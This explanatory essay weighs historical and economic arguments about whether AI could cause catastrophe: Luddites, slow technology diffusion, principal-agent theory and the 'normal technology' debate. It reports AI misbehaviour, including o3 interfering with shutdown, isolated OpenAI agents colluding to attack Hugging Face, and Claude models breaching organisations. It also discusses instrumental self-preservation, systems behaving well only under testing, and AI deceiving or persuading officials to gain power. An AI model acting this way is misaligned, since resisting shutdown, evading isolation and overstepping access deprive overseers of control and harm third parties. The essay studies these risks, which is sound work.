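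How much the person can earn depends on the price of the machine. If the machine costs £100 an hour to hire and cleans ten rooms in that time, each room costs £10, so a person who cleans one room an hour can charge up to £10 an hour. If machines become so plentiful that the price falls to 10p an hour, each room costs a penny, and nobody will pay the person more than that. The person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning but would starve on the wage. Farmers in 1950 could also have found the task at which a horse was least inferior to a tractor, but the horse's work was often worth less than the hay it ate.

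Human pay could therefore stay high if powerful AI systems remain scarce or expensive to run. Mokyr and colleagues do not rely on this possibility. They think governments may need to supplement some workers' wages and provide necessities such as food, housing and health care.

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment. Albrecht cites trials in which AI helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour and programmers finish a task 55.8% faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5.2 million more jobs between 2024 and 2034, and 17.9% more software developers. But its forecasters cannot know how capable AI will become. Young workers may be an early exception. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI.

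### From losing a job to losing control

Even if economists are right that people will always find paid work, that would not guarantee that people stay in control. The compensation mechanism works only if buyers have money that nobody can simply take, courts enforce contracts, and anyone who wants a worker's time must pay for it. The weavers' customers could create new jobs with their £25 only because it was theirs to spend. In an AI catastrophe, people would be dead or would have permanently lost the power to protect such rights.

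Comparative advantage has the same limitation. It implies that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one, but the stronger party may gain more by taking what it wants. European settlers in the Americas traded with Indigenous peoples and also took their land.

In the Luddites' time, the struggle over control was between people. Mill owners decided to buy power looms, and fewer than one man in ten could vote for the Parliament that protected the owners' property. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gained so little from early industrialisation partly because they lacked votes and the legal right to bargain together.

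Later generations won those rights and used them to improve their wages and working conditions. Their recovery is evidence that people can correct the harm a technology does while they still govern themselves. It provides no evidence about whether they could keep control of AI systems that pursue their own goals, because looms had no goals and did not resist being switched off.

The evidence about jobs is relevant to one route to catastrophe that some people fear, a gradual loss of control in which governments and companies stop needing human workers and so have less reason to care what people want. By Albrecht's argument, this is less likely if people continue to earn a large share of income, but a share of 4.5% would offer little protection. A sudden loss of control, however, could happen while everyone still had a job.

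Sceptics can also use the history of the Luddites as evidence about forecasting, because people have repeatedly misjudged the indirect effects of machines. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force could produce everything people needed. Thirty years later, that prediction has proved badly wrong. Economists in Ricardo's day made the opposite mistake when they expected weavers to adapt as easily as spinners had. Such errors are a reason to doubt any detailed account of how society will respond to AI, whether it ends in ruin or in successful adjustment.

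Past technology panics are a weaker reason to doubt predictions about a technology's direct effects than predictions about the whole economy. The Yorkshire croppers did not need to understand the whole economy to see that a machine could do their work.

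## What does the history of general-purpose technologies suggest about AI?

The technologies that changed the economy most took decades to spread through it. Sceptics argue that this slowness kept the harm manageable because people had time to notice faults and correct them. They expect AI to do no more harm than those technologies did if it spreads as slowly.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

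The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 article. They defined it as a technology that is widely used, steadily improves, and prompts further inventions, which in turn increase demand for a better version of it. Engineers designed new machines around electric motors, for instance, and the makers of those machines then wanted better motors. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers.

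The best-known list of general-purpose technologies is in Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 history of long-run growth. The earlier estimate of 3.8% from Laplace's rule is based on the 24 technologies on that list.

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 16th century | Waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
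| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

The count of 24 is open to dispute. Nanotechnology had hardly begun when the book appeared, so it had no track record. The factory system, mass production and lean production are ways of organising work, and another historian might leave them out. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey accept in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that marginal cases may be uncertain.

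A list from a book about how the West became rich may also favour technologies that turned out well. Bekar and his colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they identify these technologies by their technical characteristics and not by their effects on the economy. Even so, the list omits nuclear weapons, so anyone who uses it as a safety record leaves out the invention that most clearly threatens civilisation.

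### Why factories took decades to electrify

The standard example of slow adoption is the electric motor. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) calculates that motors supplied about 78% of factory machinery's power by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

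The delay came from how people had built factories for steam. One large engine turned a long shaft, and belts from the shaft drove every machine in the building. Owners therefore stacked factories on several floors around the engine, according to History News Network. They had to place each machine where a belt could reach it, even if the next step of the work happened elsewhere. To run a single machine, they had to keep the whole system turning.

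Some factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. The savings often disappointed them because they hadn't changed how people worked. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that until about 1910, plenty of entrepreneurs considered electricity and still chose steam.

The large gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own electric motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it. Productivity in American manufacturing surged only after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to the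 new kind of factory. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

Official statistics can make such a delay look worse than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then rises like a letter J on a graph. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around a new technology. Output and measured productivity fall by 10%, even though the ten are creating something valuable. The next year, all 100 workers are back in production and make 120 units a day. Productivity seems to jump by a third, because the statistics didn't count the redesign as an investment. After correcting for uncounted investments connected with computers, the three economists estimated that American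 productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve makes low productivity figures hard to interpret, because a useless technology and a powerful one in its early years would both produce them. Someone who doubts that AI can be dangerous therefore cannot infer that it is weak from its modest effect on productivity.

### How slow adoption could prevent a catastrophe

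Suppose a fault in a new machine kills one in 10,000 users a year, and engineers need two years of experience to find and fix it. If 10,000 people use the machine in the first year and 20,000 in the second, three die. If ten million people start using it at once, 2,000 die before the engineers fix the fault.

Electricity roughly followed the slower course. Early wiring started fires, and in 1897 insurers and engineers agreed on a national wiring code for the United States. Nearly all American homes still had no electric light at the time, so most people who wired their homes could benefit from what others had learned.

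This strengthens the sceptic's case by explaining why past technologies proved harmless, rather than only counting them. The same explanation could apply to AI if firms, courts and regulators see its faults before many people depend on it.

In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, Amar Bhidé, who studies how businesses innovate, argues that experts who compare AI to nuclear weapons ignore how gradually technology develops. He thinks AI has more in common with steam engines, aeroplanes, telephones and vaccines, which evolved through "a protracted, massively multiplayer game that defies top-down command and control".

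One of his examples shows how quickly the last stage can happen. Scientists worked on mRNA vaccines for decades, but after regulators first authorised one in December 2020, manufacturers delivered billions of doses in about a year. The fast rollout was reasonably safe because trials on tens of thousands of people came first. The example is a better argument for testing before release, which a government could require for AI, than for relying on slow adoption. If nobody can direct a technology's development, it is also hard to halt when something goes wrong.

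### What the word "absorbed" leaves out

Societies absorbed these technologies in the sense that humanity survived and most people eventually became richer, but many others did not live to share the benefits. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto sailing ships bound across the Atlantic, and many died on the way. Iron steamships helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War. In the First World War, railways took millions of soldiers to the fronts, and mass-produced shells helped sustain four years of fighting in which about nine million soldiers died. Cowen concedes something similar in his remark about printing and the religious wars.

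None of these was a catastrophe in the narrow sense, so they don't refute premise 2. They are stronger evidence against the idea that harms are corrected over time, because slave traders and generals were using the technology as they intended and got better at it with experience.

Cars fit the sceptics' account better, although Congress did not order national safety standards for them until 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. The death rate per mile has since fallen by more than three-quarters.

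Climate change is the hardest case for the argument, because people had plenty of time. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Governments agreed on their first worldwide climate treaty in 1992, and annual emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since. Gradual adoption made the problem harder to correct, because whole economies depended on engines and power stations that burned fossil fuels by the time the harm was obvious. A gradual loss of control to AI could follow the same course, with each step seeming harmless until people could no longer manage without the systems.

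### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose newsletter was the source of the earlier point about car insurance, are computer scientists at Princeton, not economists. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, is the fullest attempt to apply the history of technology to AI. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

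They separate four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in a set of slides. Invention produces a better method, such as a large language model. Application turns it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the product, perhaps to build simple apps. Adaptation comes last, when organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of the technology. Early adoption and adaptation make up diffusion, the spread of the technology through society. Buying more computer chips can speed up invention, but a hospital still has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

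Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society can intervene at many points. They add that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to adoption, while the safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without first ensuring it has the right goals.

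Kapoor and Narayanan propose maintaining that control with methods from existing engineering. Auditors can examine a system before release, and monitors can watch it in use. A fail-safe returns it to a safe state when something goes wrong. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system receives only the access it needs for its task, so a program that books meetings could not move money. These methods depend on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan predict that it will not.

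A reader could therefore accept all the essay's claims about slow diffusion and still expect a catastrophe. Economists who cite the essay to argue against catastrophe also need its argument about control, which the history of electricity does not establish.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass human abilities. Its staff, including Scott Alexander, answered Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to begin improving itself in a continuing loop within two to ten years.

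Kapoor and Narayanan examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also described a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases, a failure that helps explain why institutions are cautious.

The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Kapoor and Narayanan looked at the most conservative ones. Doctors opened ChatGPT themselves instead of waiting for hospitals to approve a sepsis tool, and in one study 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project also cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an untested update. xAI briefly took Grok offline, and millions of people kept using it afterward.

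In their September response, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that figures for doctors' use of AI often include routine tasks such as transcribing notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a sensible use. The two surveys asked different questions, but together they suggest that AI has reached doctors quickly. They don't establish how much doctors rely on it.

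Writers also disagree about what to do when a danger has no track record. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project recalls Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 on two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in cases and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" reasoned that the world seldom changes quickly and doubted the worst scenarios, though they could not say exactly why. Cowen did not choose between them but said his concerns were rising.

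The growthers were right about Covid, and the AI Futures Project accepts that other feared disasters did not happen. The useful difference is that the growthers had a measured rate of spread and knew how the virus traveled. Applying their reasoning to AI requires comparable evidence that faster AI research will lead to a loss of control.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, but Kapoor and Narayanan disagree. The figures measure different things, so each side can find support in them.

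| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Which side it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, reported by OpenAI | 400 million (February 2025) | Over 900 million (February 2026) | Fast adoption |
| US firms using AI, from a Census Bureau survey | 18% (late 2025) | 22% (mid-2026) | Slow adoption |
| Legal professionals using AI, cited by AI Futures Project | 19% | 79% a year later (2024) | Fast adoption |
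| Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion, cited by Kapoor and Narayanan | 11% (2023) | 12% (2024) | Slow adoption |

In the summer of 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. The Bureau then widened the question beyond production, so much of the apparent jump to 18% reflects the new wording.

The number of people who have tried AI doesn't show how much they depend on it. Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI added more powerful "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

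They are less convincing about ChatGPT's growth. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and they attribute such early surges to curious people, citing an apparent rise to only 200 million a year later. But the number of weekly users more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026, long after the novelty had worn off.

AI has also spread faster than the electric motor did. Fifteen years after a factory first used one, motors supplied less than 5% of factory power, whereas 22% of American firms used AI less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. This comparison overstates the difference, since a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts the occasional letter with AI. But AI is also easier to adopt, because much of the equipment it needs was already in place from two earlier general-purpose technologies, the computer and the internet. Factory owners had to install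 motors and often put up new buildings, while anyone with a computer and an internet connection can start using a chatbot the same day.

Overall, the figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that organisations change slowly, and the AI Futures Project's claim that individuals can gain access to a new capability quickly. For some dangers, individual access matters more than organisational change. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts the essay's account of jobs but rejects its reassurance about risk.

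Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. For such threats they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and the damage ran to billions of dollars. Companies responded by improving their software and paying people who reported weaknesses. The example supports their case for harms of that size, because the victims of a computer worm survive and can repair their systems.

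### Danger before wide use

The AI Futures Project's main reply to the argument that AI will spread slowly is that its scenario does not depend on most of the economy adopting AI. The important early users in the scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models, face little regulation and can put a new model to work on AI research immediately. If self-improvement produced a dangerous system at one of these companies, it would not matter how widely other industries had adopted the previous version.

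Slow adoption of a faulty machine saves lives when each death requires another user. If the first machine could kill everyone, restricting it to one user would not help. Nuclear weapons come close to this. Two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than three years after the first reactor began operating, without the technology being widely adopted.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. A system inside a company would still need electricity, chips, money and people or robots to act for it. This is a serious objection to any scenario in which intelligence alone is enough. Slow diffusion strengthens the objection, because a system would have fewer automated factories and weapons to take over. The AI Futures Project accepts that barriers are greater in industry, but expects very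 capable AI to help overcome them, for example by influencing the officials who enforce regulations. In a note to their September response, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI succeeds in improving itself.

Slow adoption could even weaken the sceptics' case if the technology improves quickly. The wiring code of 1897 helped later homeowners because their wiring was much like the wiring that had started the fires. If AI companies develop several new generations of systems while hospitals and courts are still learning to use an old one, the public's experience will be with systems unlike the most dangerous ones. Much of the evidence about those dangers would then have to come from the companies' own tests.

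## Does AI differ because it can act on its own?

People made earlier machines safer by finding faults and fixing them, and the machines never resisted repair. Critics of the argument from past panics think advanced AI could resist it. Looms and dynamos had no goals, could not plan ways around their owners and could not copy themselves. A system with goals and both of these abilities might hide a fault from its makers or stop them from correcting it.

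Carlsmith (2021) contrasts AI with a nuclear accident in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Contamination from a melted reactor is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable AI system whose goals conflicted with those of its makers would try to defeat their efforts to stop it.

### The gorilla problem

The modern version of this reply owes much to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom also argues that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources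 and staying switched on. A machine could protect its power supply without fearing death, just by working out that it will fail at its task if someone switches it off.

Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", he writes in *Human Compatible* (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). He calls this the gorilla problem, and asks how people could keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves. Some economists share the worry. In Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?*, Edoardo Campanella writes that an intelligence that could marginalise humanity is as plausible as human evolution.

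Carlsmith finds a similar argument about chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A lone human without education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power depends on culture and technology as well as intelligence. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

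Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares deny that people can shape AI systems' goals well enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can read its goals from those numbers. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet the descendants of those ancestors invented sweeteners without calories. They expect AI systems to acquire goals just as far from what their makers intended, and they expect a superhuman system with such goals to kill everyone.

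The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can miss its target, but not by how much. Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can test a system and retrain it before release. That advantage shrinks if the system can recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### Four properties of an agent

*If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) uses "agent" for anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and corporations. Nobody expects a thermostat to cause a catastrophe, so the critics' argument must depend on something more specific. People often conflate four properties when they call an AI an agent.

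| System | Pursues a goal? | Plans? | Resists correction? | Outperforms people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | No | No | No | At weaving |
| Thermostat | Holds a set temperature | No | No | At holding a temperature |
| Chess program | Tries to win | Within the game | No | At chess |
| Embezzling accountant | Yes | Yes | Hides the losses | No |
| The AI that critics fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | At tasks that bring power |

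To show that the record of past tools is a poor guide to AI, critics need to establish only that AI can pursue goals and plan. An embezzler who learns that auditors check every payment over £10,000 will start making payments of £9,900, whereas boilers have never adjusted to their inspectors' methods.

Critics need all four properties to show that catastrophe is likely. The accountant has three of them, but auditors and police usually catch embezzlers because they are at least as capable. Carlsmith's argument only requires AI to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

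A chess program plans well but does nothing to protect its power supply, because it models only the chessboard. It lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which means planning with a reasonably accurate picture of what it could gain from power over people and the real world. A planner with this awareness may resist correction even though nobody designed it to.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun disagrees, saying that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a machine will acquire the same behaviour as a means to whatever goal it has. But he thinks machines can be kept from resisting being switched off. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes his remedy, which is to make a machine uncertain about its true objective. It can then treat people's decision to switch it off as evidence that it may be making a mistake, which gives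 it a reason to let them. It is not yet known whether companies can build powerful systems this way.

Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, so self-copying is less new than critics sometimes suggest. But a worm doesn't work out new ways around its victims' defences, so once programmers understand it, they can usually stop every copy with the same fix.

Someone can accept that AI is different and still think disaster unlikely. Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe into six premises, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to humanity's permanent loss of power, and assigned each a probability. His estimate was about 5% for such a catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

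### Hanson's answer: economics already has agents

Hanson argues in his Quillette essay that economists are used to studying clever agents. Most economic theory, he notes, concerns the abstract agents of game theory, who always make the best possible move. People also already live among corporations and governments, which he calls "superintelligent" because they perform mental tasks that no single person could. Such organisations supply most of today's AI, and he expects law, competition and monitoring to keep that AI in check.

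Hanson argues that the law can restrain an AI without a conscience because punishment and disapproval are also the main reasons people obey it. Working adults could rob and kill the retired, but he thinks they refrain mainly because a group that seized other people's property would make the next seizure easier and might become its victims, and only secondarily out of kindness.

Competition lets customers switch if an AI serves them badly. It also limits persuasion. Advertisers have long been better at influencing people than people are at resisting, but rival persuaders and trusted advisers offer some protection. Hanson thinks AI advisers could do the same.

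As for monitoring, he says owners have good reason to test their systems, including for deception, because they and their customers suffer most of the harm when one misbehaves. He expects the worst failures in this setting to resemble military coups or managers stealing from shareholders, which rarely threaten the rest of the world. Where outsiders might suffer more than the owners, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He also advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it. Because AI systems are easy to copy, he expects competition to keep their wages near subsistence, so freeing them would cost their owners little.

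The comparison with organisations is the strongest part of this answer, because some organisations have escaped control and later lost their power. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. But Carlsmith notes that human organisations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values. A firm that planned to poison a city would need chemists and drivers, and any of them could call the police. If AI systems did every job in the firm, probably no one inside it would call the police.

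Hanson's example of the retired has a similar weakness. Workers have parents and expect to grow old, so they benefit from a rule that protects the old, but AIs do not become human. The threat of punishment works on an AI only if it has something to lose and the courts are strong enough to take it. The restraints Hanson describes are therefore most convincing while AI systems are divided among many owners and no group of the systems could overpower the state.

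### What an agency rent is

Economists study delegation as the principal–agent problem. A principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. This use of "agent" is older than the one in AI and covers estate agents, managers and lawyers.

Suppose a woman owns a shop and hires a manager. A good year brings in £100,000 more than a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80% if the manager works hard and 40% if he takes it easy. He dislikes hard work but would do it for an extra £10,000.

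The owner can't see how hard the manager works, only whether the year was good, so she offers him a bonus for a good year. If she could see his effort, she would pay him £10,000 for it. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £25,000 to make the effort worthwhile (40% × £25,000 = £10,000). A manager who works hard gets the bonus 80% of the time, which costs the owner £20,000 a year on average. That is £10,000 more than he needed for his effort, and this surplus is his agency rent.

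Now suppose the shop's results depend more on luck, and hard work raises the chance of a good year only from 40% to 60%. The bonus must rise to £50,000, which costs the owner £30,000 a year on average. The extra effort earns her only £20,000, so she doesn't offer the bonus and the manager doesn't work hard. Both lose, because effort costing the manager £10,000 would have brought in £20,000. Economists call this kind of loss agency failure.

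In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) used this theory to argue against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, while people gradually lose influence over society. He added that some systems might come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson took this to mean that agency losses, the losses from imperfect delegation, would grow so large that people would end up far worse off than without AI. He thought it more plausible that these losses would grow in proportion to the benefits. If AI doubled the value of what people did, it might also double their agency losses, and they would still be better off.

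Hanson added that the research has never found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. The usual models assume perfectly rational agents, and those agents earn only modest rents. In the shop, for example, the manager makes no mistakes but gains only £10,000. Hanson also imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help to run a kingdom. He doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off.

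In 1483, Edward V became king of England at twelve, with his uncle Richard as his official protector. Richard took the throne within three months, and Edward was never seen in public again. This one case is weak evidence, since advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. A fair test would compare how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones, and check whether abler advisers were more dangerous. Still, Edward's case shows that an adviser can seize power from the person he is meant to protect. The shop example leaves out this risk, because the worst its manager could do was slack off.

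### What the research on delegation leaves out

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson asked economists whether their research counts against an AI catastrophe. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists rarely need such models because they more often study cases in which the principal is more capable, such as a bank that exploits its customers' mistakes.

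Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but many fears about AI concern actions that nobody foresaw. In Russell's book, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that a model with unforeseen actions would be easy to write. If the principal rewards an outcome and overlooks a deadly way to achieve it, she may reward the agent for killing everyone. This result follows so directly from the assumptions that economists have had little reason to study it. Garrett warned against treating the lack of research as evidence that it cannot happen.

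The theory also usually assumes that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that human institutions may be too weak to enforce anything against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson accept this for the most pessimistic scenarios, but argue that people would soon notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using those systems. That seems optimistic, because a system might honour its contracts until it no longer needed to, and a firm that noticed a problem might keep using the system for fear of losing business to a rival.

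They also asked Christiano whether Hanson had understood him. Christiano said he didn't expect unusually high agency rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and people would have created a competitor they might later come into conflict with. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to a war. Economists can use the theory to estimate how much an agent earns, but not whether it will spend the money on weapons. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said the reply baffled him, because he had taken agency failure to be Christiano's whole point. He added that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he saw no reason for AI to do so more suddenly than others.

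Carlier and Davidson conclude that the existing research provides little evidence for or against an AI catastrophe. Hanson has objected that anyone can dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that people who expect a gap in intelligence to cause huge losses should build a model that shows it. That request is reasonable, but Hanson himself cited the research as reassurance. If almost none of it covers agents more capable than their principals, its failure to find a danger is weak evidence that there is none.

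Economists have begun to fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's instructions to a contract that doesn't cover every situation, such as a delivery of rotten peas. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others, so prices fail to direct resources to where people need them. This work supports Hanson's view that economics can describe AI agents, but not his expectation that the losses will be modest.

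### An AI has no body of its own

The political economist Blair Fix argues that intelligence matters less than the ability to survive and reproduce. A living cell can feed, repair and copy itself because billions of years of evolution have refined it, whereas a chatbot depends on data centres that people supply with power and spare parts. Fix thinks a chatbot would last a few seconds without those people. He concludes that the existential risk from a system without a self-sustaining body is "precisely zero", because people can always shut it off.

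Fix, like Kapoor and Narayanan, is right that an AI depends on things outside itself. To outlast humanity, it would first need mines, chip factories and power stations that ran without people, and building them would take time and leave plenty of evidence.

This dependence doesn't reduce the risk to zero. Dictators also depend on other people for food, and they stay in power by paying, deceiving or frightening those people. An AI with money and skill at persuasion might do the same, and it would have a reason to cooperate until it could manage without people. An AI could also cause a disaster that it wouldn't survive, for example by helping to release a pathogen that killed everyone, including the people who keep its data centres running.

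### Can people keep AI as a tool?

Sceptics can also accept that an AI agent would be dangerous and propose not building one. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route that the driver can follow or ignore. Hanson similarly doubts that capable AI will naturally become an agent.

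Competition, which Hanson counts on to make AI behave, also pushes companies to supervise it less, because people will pay for autonomy. A program that only finds the best flight leaves its user to enter the passport details and rebook if the airline cancels. Shahidi and Rusak, economists who study the market for AI agents, expect demand to depend partly on how users trade off the quality of decisions against the effort they save. By this reasoning, some customers will accept somewhat worse decisions to avoid making them themselves. A company that required human approval at every step would then lose those customers to one that didn't.

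Governments could still require human approval where mistakes are most dangerous, as they already require a doctor's signature for many medicines. Without such rules, commercial pressure makes it unlikely that AI will remain a tool everywhere.

### How much AI already does alone

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete without help. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, about a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years. METR corrected its method in March 2026, however, and lowered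 the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Later models had longer time horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

A 12-hour horizon means the model still fails half of such tasks. The tasks also have clear measures of success, unlike much ordinary work, so the figures don't show that AI could run a company. But they do show that customers can delegate jobs so long that approving each step would take up most of the time saved. They also make it harder to justify putting off work on AI's dangers. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and compared early work on its dangers to asking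 people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

### When AI agents exceeded their instructions

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Palisade Research, 2025) describes experiments that tested whether AI models resist correction. OpenAI's o3 model was solving maths problems when it was told that its computer would soon shut down. It interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The large drop suggests that o3 had mostly treated finishing the problems as the more important instruction, but the remaining seven cases are harder to explain that way. The researchers could have switched the computer off at any time.

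The most serious known incident took place outside the laboratory. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's independent investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

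Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports another case. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

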